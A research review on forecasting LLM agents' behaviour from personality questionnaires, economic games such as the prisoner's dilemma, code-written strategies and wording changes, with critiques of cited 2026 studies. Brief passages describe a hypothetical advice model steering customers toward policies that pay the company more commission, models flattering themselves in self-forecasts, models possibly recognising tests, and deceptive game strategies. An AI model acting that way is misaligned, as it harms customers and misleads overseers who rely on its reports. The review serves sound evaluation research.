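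Human questionnaires might also measure the wrong traits in models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyses 50 models' answers to 45 human questionnaires and finds that a single dimension accounts for 47.1% of the differences between models. This suggests that models may not differ on the many traits that distinguish people.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questions specifically for models, about habits such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The five resulting scales were very reliable, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. But when 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-ratings, although the correlation for verbosity was 0.40. People rated caution more reliably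 than any other quality, yet its correlation with self-rated caution was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

A model's description of itself may contain nothing specific to that model. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to forecast their own behaviour in nine evaluations. In one, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each of several academic subjects. On held-out conditions, the forecasts had an average correlation of 0.04 with the model's actual behaviour. Using the average behaviour of other models as the forecast gave a correlation of 0.53.

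Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). Asking a model about itself mainly made its estimates more flattering. Without the test questions, models' estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

### An agreeable adviser with a conflict of interest

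Suppose an insurance company wants a model to recommend policies to customers. It gives the model an agreeableness questionnaire ten times, and the model scores 5 out of 5 every time. The model's instructions mention that the company earns more commission on some policies than on others.

In a first trial, the model recommends the best policy for the customer 95% of the time when that policy also pays the most commission, but only 30% of the time when another policy pays more. The company then runs a second trial of 40 conversations, half of them with a conflict of interest. The model recommends the best policy in 19 of the 20 conversations without a conflict and in six of the 20 with one.

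A manager who took the perfect score to mean a 90% chance of good advice in every conversation would have a log loss of 0.93. Forecasting 62.5%, the average from the first trial, would reduce the loss to 0.66. Also taking into account whether a conflict was present would reduce it to 0.40. The questionnaire score is the same in every conversation, so it cannot distinguish conversations with a conflict from those without one.

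The score might be accurate in a sense, because a model that favours the higher commission is being agreeable to the company. A statement about being considerate to others doesn't cover whose interests come first when they conflict.

### Building a profile from choices

Instead of asking models to describe themselves, researchers can record what they choose. For *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible options. In one, the model can organise six bags of groceries or leave everything in the bags until it is needed. The scenarios cover 20 patterns of behaviour, such as organisation, obedience and financial risk-taking. They also vary the model's role, which can be to make its own choice, give advice or carry out a task.

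The resulting profiles differed from the models' questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points. Profiles built from separate halves of the scenarios had an average correlation of 0.93, so they were stable. The average correlation between roles was lower, at 0.76, so a model's choices for itself are an imperfect guide to how it will carry out a task. Correlations this high could also arise if all models had similar preferences. To show that a profile is informative about one model, researchers would need to compare it with the average profile of the other models.

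Liu and colleagues used held-out scenarios to test whether they could control a model's behaviour, rather than predict it. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with each behaviour, then strengthened or weakened them while the model answered new scenarios. On average, strengthening the patterns raised the share of choices for the targeted option from 21% to 83%, and weakening them lowered it to 10%. They did not test whether a profile predicts what a model will do in open conversation or when dealing with another agent.

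The 20 patterns still came from human questionnaires. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead derived 23 dimensions from 408 records of AI agents doing everyday tasks. One dimension is whether an agent asks the user questions before answering, afterwards or not at all. They then used the dimensions to label the behaviour of eight models on 17 new tasks. With these labels, a simple classifier correctly identified which of two models had done a task 92.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% using Schwartz's values and 50% by guessing.

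This is held-out evidence that agents have recognisable habits, but it comes from identifying models by their behaviour, whereas a user needs to predict how a known model will behave. The evidence also mostly concerns working style. Knowing whether an agent asks questions before helping a parent limit a child's tablet use is little help in predicting whether it would recommend the policy with the higher commission.

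## Thirty-eight games played by 25 models

Economic games are designed to put an agent's interests in conflict with a partner's. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. The study contains 51,906 trials, each a complete game, and 826,990 individual decisions.

### How the models played

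In every round, the model received the rules, a record of the earlier rounds and a request to choose. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that a word like "cooperate" could not sway the choice. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number.

Affonso took this format from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that a capable model in that study did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but badly in the "battle of the sexes", where both players gain by choosing the same option, though each prefers a different one.

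All 25 models played against simple programs with fixed strategies. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 of these programs. One always cooperates and another always defects. "Tit-for-tat" cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. "Grim trigger" cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game.

Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, also played against copies of themselves (self-play) and against each other (cross-play), with five trials of each pairing. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against the fixed strategies, once per game. These nine account for 3,937 of the trials, so the study has far less evidence on the larger models, and none on how they treat a partner that is also a language model.

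### Similar coordination, very different cooperation

The models differed more in how often they cooperated than in how often they coordinated. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.5. In coordination games, the models' choices matched their partners' in 62% to 85% of rounds, with a coefficient of variation of only 0.06. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because two players choosing between two options at random match half the time, which leaves less room for coordination rates to differ.

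The cooperation rates are averages over ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and three problems about sharing a resource, a restaurant bill and a crowded bar. In experiments, people cooperate in about 37% of their choices in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which is near the middle of the models' range.

Affonso reports that models that cooperated more in other games did not demand less when bargaining over a sum of money. Someone choosing a model to negotiate would therefore learn little from its score in the prisoner's dilemma.

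### Cooperation after a partner's last move

Affonso measured how each model responds to its partner by calculating how often it cooperated after its partner had cooperated and how often it cooperated after its partner had defected. Together, these two conditional rates form a very simple response function.

The table shows how much these two rates help a forecaster. The log losses are calculated from Affonso's counts for rounds 2 to 10. One forecast uses only the model's average cooperation in those rounds, and the other also uses the partner's last move.

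| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Log loss from average | Log loss from partner's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |

GPT-5 Nano is the most predictable model in the table and the worst partner. It nearly always defects, so knowing its partner's last move makes no difference to the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same information cuts the loss by more than half.

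The rates were scored on the same rounds used to calculate them, not on held-out rounds. This makes little difference for the same mix of partners, because only two rates were fitted to hundreds of rounds. Affonso did not test whether the rates predict a model's behaviour with partners left out of the calculation.

Affonso uses the two rates to sort models into types. "Strict reciprocators", such as Claude Opus 4.6, usually return cooperation and rarely cooperate after a defection. "Grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Pro, return cooperation but almost never forgive. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate whatever the partner does. Llama 3.3 70B is an "anti-reciprocator" because it cooperated more often with partners that had just defected. Several other models fall between these types, with moderate or weak reciprocity.

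The difference between the first two types is doubtful. GPT-4.1 cooperated after 1.5% of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Affonso classes it as a strict reciprocator. The two rates also depend only on the previous move, so they cannot show whether a player holds a grudge. Suppose a partner defects in round 3 and cooperates from then on. Tit-for-tat defects in round 4 and cooperates again from round 5, while grim trigger never cooperates again. Both strategies cooperate after 0% of defections, and a perfect tit-for-tat player would count as a grudge-holder under Affonso's thresholds.

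Telling them apart requires a longer stretch of play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used whole sequences of moves. They trained classifiers on simulated games played by textbook strategies with occasional random errors, then used the classifiers to identify the strategy that best matched each language model's play.

The conditional rates are more useful for checking comparisons between models that met different partners. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 32 percentage points more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but Opus's partners had just cooperated before 72% of its choices, compared with 50% for Haiku. The conditional rates imply that if both had met partners that cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, a gap of 12 points. This correction goes too far, because some of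 the cooperation Opus met was a response to its own. The true gap is probably between 12 and 32 points.

### The last round

A partner can't punish a defection in round 10, the last round, so two players who care only about their own points should both defect then. That means nothing they do in round 9 can change what happens in round 10, so they should defect in round 9 as well, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction. People don't follow it fully, but in experiments their cooperation typically falls to 10–20% by the final round.

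| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate in round 9. In round 10, when a partner could no longer respond to a betrayal, Opus still cooperated in 57% of games, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of its 61. Gemini's earlier record was therefore a misleading guide to what it would do in that round.

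The response function makes this mistake worse. If the partner cooperated in round 9, Gemini 3 Pro's conditional rate puts the chance of cooperation in round 10 at 77.5%. The model always defected in that round, so the forecast has a log loss of 1.49, more than twice the 0.69 of a 50% forecast. Accounting for whether the round is the last would make the forecast almost perfect. But a user who had watched the model only in the middle of long relationships would have no data showing that the last round mattered.

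Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates at the end because it values cooperation for its own sake, and notes that it mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even in the last round. A simpler explanation is that the model kept responding to its partner's last move in its usual way. If about 60% of its partners had just cooperated, this would lead it to cooperate in about 57% of final rounds. Affonso acknowledges that the model may just not have applied backward induction. The two explanations would lead to different predictions for a final round with much higher stakes, which the study did not test.

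Other experiments show that last-round defection depends on the model and on what it knows. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in a public goods game and found no defection in the last round, even when the prompt said it was the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing how many rounds there would be, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end.

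Some models may defect in the last round because they learned that players usually do in such games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs so that cooperating always earned more, which removed any reason to defect in the last round. Three of the ten models still defected in that round.

### Changes between versions

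Cooperation by OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso concludes that cooperation shifts unpredictably from one generation to the next.

The OpenAI figures mix up generation and size, because Nano models are smaller than Mini models. Among the Mini models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 38.5% and then to 6.3%. Among the Nano models, it fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Cooperation therefore declined within both sizes, but the decline for Mini models was eightfold rather than the 33-fold that Affonso reports. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would raise the defection rate from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is not quite double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this change would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

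The trend also does not extend to OpenAI's larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception to the rise among Google's models, since it cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (35.7% against 56.2%).

Open models make it easier to separate the effects of size and generation, because their developers publish their sizes. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model of the same size, cooperated in all of them. Size matters too, since within the Qwen3 generation the model with 4 billion parameters never cooperated and the one with 8 billion always did.

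Knowing a model's developer barely improves a forecast of its cooperation rate, although Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. Affonso's figures include 22 models whose developer has another model in the study. Forecasting each one's rate from the average of its developer's other models gives an average error of 17.2 percentage points, compared with 17.8 when using the average of all other models.

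A model's previous version is also a poor guide to its cooperation. The study includes ten pairs of successive models from the same product line, such as one Mini or Flash model and the next. Both models in each pair met the same kinds of partner, but cooperation changed by an average of 18.6 points from one to the other. It changed by less than 2 points in the two Anthropic pairs, Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, but these were minor updates.

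Newer models have since replaced those that Affonso tested, so the scores mainly show how much models can differ and don't predict how a current model will behave. The pattern may also be changing. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models trained to reason before answering cooperated at more similar rates than earlier models, and their cooperation depended more heavily on the partner's strategy.

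Retesting is cheap. The whole study cost $1,950 in fees, and the trials of Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $69, so a company that relies on a model's cooperation could repeat the relevant games whenever the model changes.

But results for the same model may differ between laboratories. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 19.9% of rounds across Affonso's ten games. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whether the prompt showed no earlier rounds or as many as 80.

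### Tilli's case against relying on games

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that experiments like these are weak evidence about how agents will behave in real settings. One problem is that the games are too simple. A prisoner's dilemma has two options and known payoffs, while a real negotiation may have many options and uncertain consequences. But when a game is made more realistic, it becomes hard to tell whether an agent failed to cooperate or failed to understand the situation.

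Models also respond to details of the description that are unrelated to the incentives, and their training data probably included discussions of the classic games. They may recognise that they are being tested. An agent that isn't good at pursuing its own goals may cooperate without having weighed the alternative, and its cooperation would then give false reassurance about more capable successors.

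*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this last concern. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster may destroy everything the players kept. When the probability of disaster was zero, contributing only reduced what a player kept, yet four of the five models still contributed between 18 and 37 units on average. Only one of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also in Affonso's study; the other four include Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna.

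Models sometimes understand the incentives but barely respond to them. In separate questions about low and high risks, three of the five mostly knew whether contributing or keeping the money would pay more, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. Their answers did not predict their actions, as was also the case with personality questionnaires.

Tilli proposes measuring the separate properties that produce cooperation or conflict. Her examples include whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, whether it is spiteful, how well it predicts others' responses, whether it follows norms and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would use many different tasks to measure how strongly an agent has each property, and would also study how each property affects what happens when agents interact. Simulated games would still be useful for testing whether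 agents with known properties produce the predicted result.

The shared-pool experiment shows how such a test could work, although Huynh and colleagues did not design it as one. In groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, almost every player contributed exactly 2 units per round. Six players contributing 2 units for ten rounds reach exactly 120, and these groups never failed. Groups of Qwen3-235B contributed at a similar rate but usually stopped in the last round. A forecaster who knew these two habits would predict that a group of five Gemini players and one Qwen player would fail, because the pool ends at 118 if the Qwen player contributes nothing in the last round.

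The researchers ran this mixed group in 30 games, and it failed in 19. The forecast based on the two habits was right those 19 times, while one based on the Gemini groups' perfect record would have been right 11 times. Forecasting from the habits was useful but far from certain, even in a game with simple arithmetic.

Tilli acknowledges that, under her approach, earlier results might lose their value if researchers overlook or badly define an important property, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. A test of commitment-keeping could also depend on details of its description, just as a prisoner's dilemma does. Using many tasks for each property makes this dependence easier to detect, but it doesn't guarantee that the property is a stable disposition.

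### Strategies written as code

Another way to make an agent predictable is to have it commit to a strategy in advance. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a game in ordinary language and then translate it into a computer program. The program then played the game in place of the model.

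The researchers used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" to request "collective" strategies, and words such as "opportunistic" to request "selfish" ones. They collected 9,216 programs for three games: a public goods game, a game in which enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game about harvesting a shared resource.

Developers can read such a program and reject it before anyone uses it. For example, one selfish program by GPT-5.4 Mini defects in the first and last rounds. It also defects for the rest of the game once fewer than half of the other players have cooperated in two consecutive rounds. A developer can see both rules in the code without waiting until round 10.

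Developers can also run the program against every possible history of a small game. In a seven-round game with three opponents, 0, 1, 2 or 3 of them can cooperate in each round, which gives 5,461 possible histories of up to six rounds, counting the empty one at the start. Willis and colleagues ran every program on all of them, 30 times each because some programs make random choices. This gives a complete response function for that game, whereas Affonso's two rates give only a rough summary.

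The instructions had a large effect on cooperation. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective programs cooperated 68% of the time across these histories, and its selfish programs 8%. The difference was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose collective programs cooperated 39% of the time and selfish programs 14%. Selfish programs from all three models almost always defected in the last round.

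The researchers then put up to 256 programs in a group. Groups of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs earned almost the lowest possible total in the public goods game. Groups of Gemini's selfish programs did well because those programs were more likely to cooperate at the start. In a resource game, Gemini's collective programs managed the resource well in groups of four but badly in groups of 64, even when every player used one.

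In a further simulation, 512 users chose a model and an attitude, and sometimes copied other users who were earning more. The table shows the results. Welfare is the group's total earnings, scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
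| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In a small group, a few cooperative users sometimes end up together and earn enough that others copy them, but this rarely happens in a large group, where selfishness spreads. Inspecting each program separately would not reveal this, so developers also need to test programs in groups of realistic size. The simulation is more useful as evidence of a risk than as a forecast of any real market, because it assumes users switch freely and care only about earnings.

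This predictability comes with less flexibility. A program can respond to earlier moves as its code specifies, but it cannot revise its strategy, talk to its partners or handle a situation its author did not anticipate. A purchasing agent that followed such a program could not respond to a supplier's unexpected offer of faster delivery. The games also allow only two actions, and players see how many others cooperated but not which ones. Reading the program shows only what the program will do, and the model that wrote it may behave differently if it later plays the game directly.

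Readable code can also help opponents. If an opponent sees that a program will defect in round 10, it can defect in round 9. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs for games in which players submit code that others can inspect. Some of the strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recovers some flexibility by leaving strategies in ordinary language and having a language model interpret them. People can still read a strategy beforehand, but to know its outcome, they also have to predict how the model will interpret it.

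## Whether behaviour carries over when the same game is described differently

Affonso gave the options in each game neutral labels, but a deployed agent will face the same incentives described as a price war, a joint project or a favour to a friend. A forecast based on one description is useful only if the agent behaves similarly under the others.

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play the prisoner's dilemma and three related games in five settings, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends. Each model played each combination of game and setting 300 times. The setting affected GPT-3.5's choices more than the game did, while the reverse was true of GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

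Some of the changes behind these averages are near-complete reversals. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, estimated cooperation rates from Lorè and Heydari's charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business meeting but cooperated 98.7% of the time with a friend. LLaMa-2's cooperation rose from 3.3% to 91.3%, and GPT-3.5's from 8.7% to 32.3%. GPT-3.5 changed least, mainly because it seldom cooperated in either setting.

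### Separating payoffs from presentation

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) studies portability, which is how well a description of behaviour fitted under some wordings of a game holds under another wording with the same payoffs. The paper splits each decision into x, the features that affect the payoffs, and z, everything else about how the prompt presents it. In the ultimatum game, x includes the sum of money, the possible offers and what happens after a rejection. Whether the prompt calls the proposer "Participant 365" or "Employee 47" is part of z.

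They used seven games, each played once. Four were the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. The fifth was a choice between two lotteries, and the sixth was a set of two-player games with two options per player and random payoffs. The seventh was the "beauty contest", in which everyone picks a number and whoever comes closest to a given multiple of the average wins.

The researchers used ChatGPT to help write 40 wordings of each game. In one version of the dictator game, the money is a surprise performance bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project. They also varied the payoffs at random, so the dictator had between $250 and $2,000 to divide. They collected about 1.9 million answers.

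For each comparison, they chose some wordings as sources and a different one as the target. They fitted a linear regression to the answers from the source wordings, using only x to predict the action. In the dictator game, this is a straight line relating the gift to the money available. They fitted a second regression to 70% of the answers from the target wording, then used both regressions to predict the other 30%. If the model's behaviour is portable, the two should predict equally well.

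The second regression sets a ceiling on accuracy. Comparing the two forecasts shows how much accuracy the forecaster loses when the wording changes. To judge whether either forecast is good, we would need to compare it with a simple baseline, such as the average gift.

### Total variation distance

To compare the regressions, Dong and colleagues pair each prediction with the model's actual choice and work out how common each pair is. Total variation distance measures how much the two sets of pairs differ:

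TV = ½ Σ |P(ŷ, a) − Q(ŷ, a)|

Here ŷ is the predicted action and a is the actual one. P is the share of test decisions with a given pair (ŷ, a) when the predictions come from the source wordings, and Q is the share when they come from the target wording. The distance is 0 if P and Q are equal for every pair, and 1 if no pair occurs in both cases.

The table gives an invented example with ten decisions in the dictator game.

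| Predicted gift | Actual gift | Regression from other wordings | Regression from this wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Small | Large | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | Small | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Large | Large | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The differences add up to 6 decisions out of 10, or 0.6, and half of that is 0.3.

This number is the most that the two regressions' average scores can differ under any scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the predicted and actual choices. Suppose a user gives each forecast 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The regression from other wordings averages 0.5 and the regression from this wording averages 0.8, a gap of 0.3. No other such rule gives a larger gap, because this one gives 1 point to every pair of predicted and actual choices that is more common under one regression than the other, and 0 to the rest. Most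 rules give a smaller gap. For example, the gap is 0.2 for a user who minds only when a small gift follows a prediction of a large one.

Researchers can use this measure without knowing what users care about. But it describes the worst case, and the worst scoring rule may be one that nobody would use.

### Large differences between games

Dong and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1-nano on all seven games. The distance averaged 0.349 overall, and model averages ranged from 0.308 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B. The distance varied much more between games than between models. The last column of the table shows how the average changed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of an immediate answer.

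| Game | Possible actions | Average distance | Change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 2 | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Two-option games | 2 | about 0.200 | −0.265 |
| Beauty contest | 11 to 51 | about 0.200 | −0.010 |
| Public goods | 301 to 2,001 | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | 50,001 to 200,001 | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator | 251 to 2,001 | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | 1,001 to 10,001 | 0.525 | −0.044 |

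Across all the games, reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but the effect was very uneven. For Gemma-3-12B, it cut the distance by 85% in the two-option games and raised it by 31% in the dictator game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when it leads a model to work through the payoffs and hurts when it leads to talk of fairness, which depends more on the story. This explanation is incomplete, because fairness came up in 89% of the models' reasoning about the ultimatum game, where portability got worse, but also in 96% of their reasoning about public goods, where portability improved.

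The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its average distance was 0.049 for lotteries, 0.129 for the beauty contest and 0.049 for the two-option games, compared with 0.025, 0.161 and 0.031 for the best of the other models. DeepSeek-R1 did well in all three games but came first only in the beauty contest. These games also had the smallest distances overall, so the results don't show whether this kind of training helps in the dictator or trust game.

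### How much of the gap comes from the measurement

Dong and colleagues observe that portability is worst in games that invite thoughts of fairness, cooperation or reciprocity. But those are also the four games with hundreds or thousands of possible actions, and the number of actions matters because of how they calculate the distance.

They sort the predictions into 20 groups of equal size but leave the actual choices ungrouped. Suppose that, for two test decisions, one regression predicts a small gift and then a large one, and the other predicts the reverse. If the model gave $500 both times, both regressions produce the same two pairs of prediction and choice, and the distance is 0. If it gave $500 and then $501, no pair matches, and the distance is 1. Many such differences cancel out when only two actions are possible, but few do when there are thousands.

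A small change in behaviour can therefore produce a large distance. Suppose a model gives half its money under the target wording and $22 more than half under the other wordings. If the endowments are spread evenly, the predicted gifts span about $900, so each of the 20 groups is about $45 wide. The $22 difference moves about half of the predictions into a different group, so the distance is about 0.5. In a game with two options, a shift of the same relative size would typically give a distance of 0.05 or less.

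These figures happen to be close to the reported averages for the dictator game (0.525) and lottery choice (0.052). This doesn't prove that behaviour carries over equally well in both games, since wording may actually have changed gifts by far more than $22. But a tenfold difference in the score is weak evidence of a tenfold difference in behaviour. Predictions also vary by chance from one group to another. Fitting two regressions to separate samples of answers to the same wording would show how much of the 0.349 is due to chance.

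The effect of changing the wording looks much smaller when measured by ordinary prediction error. The regression from other wordings had a typical error about 3% larger than the regression from the target wording when models answered immediately, and about 1% larger when they reasoned first. This measure also changes the ranking of the games. Behaviour carries over about as badly in the two-option games as in the trust game, with errors about 3% larger in both.

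Four more flexible models gave even higher average distances than the linear model, from 0.372 to 0.611, so the linear model is not the cause of the high distances. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that flexible models detect more differences in behaviour. However, the extra prediction error stayed at about 2% for every type of model. The flexible models may instead make more erratic predictions, which land in different groups more often. A linear model can also miss real changes, because it predicts only the average action. For example, an AI system that always gives half under one wording, and either everything or nothing under another, could look perfectly portable.

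Wording has some effect on choices. Adding it to x as a predictor explained another 7.6% of the variation in choices when models answered immediately and 3.4% when they reasoned first. In the two-option games, the figure fell from 18.4% without reasoning to 1.7% with it, which supports the finding that reasoning helps in those games.

Having fewer options may also make models less sensitive to wording. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, on two games about shared resources. The prompt filled in a suggested number, which the model could change. Models moved towards the suggestion less when they had three options than when they had 31. They also moved towards it less when the prompt told them to select whatever number they preferred.

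Comparing the amounts that models give directly avoids the problems with the distance. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models on ten neutral wordings of the dictator game. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an equal split under every wording, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's gifts varied widely. Gemini gave far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". An average across models for the dictator game therefore doesn't show how much wording affects each one.

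### Whether an aligned agent must be portable

Dong and colleagues also argue that a lack of portability is evidence of misalignment. They call an agent aligned if it always does what is best for the person evaluating it. For their proof, they assume that the evaluator's payoff depends only on x, and that each x has exactly one best response, B(x). An aligned agent chooses B(x) under every wording, so two wordings with the same x must produce the same behaviour. If the behaviour differs, the agent is doing something worse than B(x) under at least one wording.

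The converse is false: an agent that keeps all the money in every version of the dictator game is portable, whatever the evaluator wants.

The assumption of a single best response often fails. An evaluator who cares only about the total money is indifferent between every split in a dictator game, so an agent could give away half under one wording and nothing under another without making that evaluator worse off. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be perfectly aligned without being portable if several responses are equally good. Near-ties are a problem too. If giving $500 is best, an agent that gives $501 under one wording counts as misaligned, although the evaluator may lose almost nothing.

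People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when the experimenter calls it a community game than when it is called a Wall Street game. The label doesn't change the game's payoffs, but it can signal which norm applies and what the other player will probably do. This makes it harder to defend the assumption that wording never affects the payoff a player can expect.

The best choice in a game can depend on what the other player will do. Suppose every dollar sent in a trust game triples. If the partner returns half, the sender gets back $1.50 per dollar and should send everything. If the partner returns a quarter, the sender gets back 75 cents per dollar and should send nothing. The partner is an anonymous participant in Dong and colleagues' basic version of this game, but a business partner in some of their rewritten versions. An agent that expects a business partner to return more has a good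 reason to treat the two versions differently. Similarly, the player who divides the money in a dictator game might feel more entitled to keep a bonus than to keep leftover research money.

Researchers could deal with this by including the relationship between the players in x. An agent that treated strangers and business partners differently would then still be portable if it was consistent with each. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding before a test which changes are relevant to the claim being tested. This is easy for a change from prose to bullet points but harder for a change from "colleague" to "friend". GPT-4's behaviour with friends is a borderline case. Its explanations emphasised the long-term relationship, which people also care about, but Lorè and Heydari note that this contradicted the description of the game.

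### Tests of newer models

The models that Dong and colleagues tested are old by late 2026, and three were small even when new. Researchers have not published the same portability scores for the leading models, but in other experiments wording still had large effects on some newer ones.

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about AI risks, each with the structure of a standard game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the share of choices that were best for the players jointly. The average drop was 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a game where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash,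 but barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models made the self-interested choice in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. Much of this change may be reasonable. An arms race, for example, endangers people other than the two players, and the payoff table doesn't include harm to them.

The effects that Ye and colleagues found are harder to justify. They had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and told each copy to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. They gave these instructions as prose, as bullet points or as a table. In a separate test, they kept the prose format and reworded the rules of the game, for example replacing "defect" with "exploit". The table below shows the resulting changes in cooperation, in percentage points.

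| Model | Bullet points instead of prose | Table instead of prose | Largest difference between rewordings of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | 8.8 |

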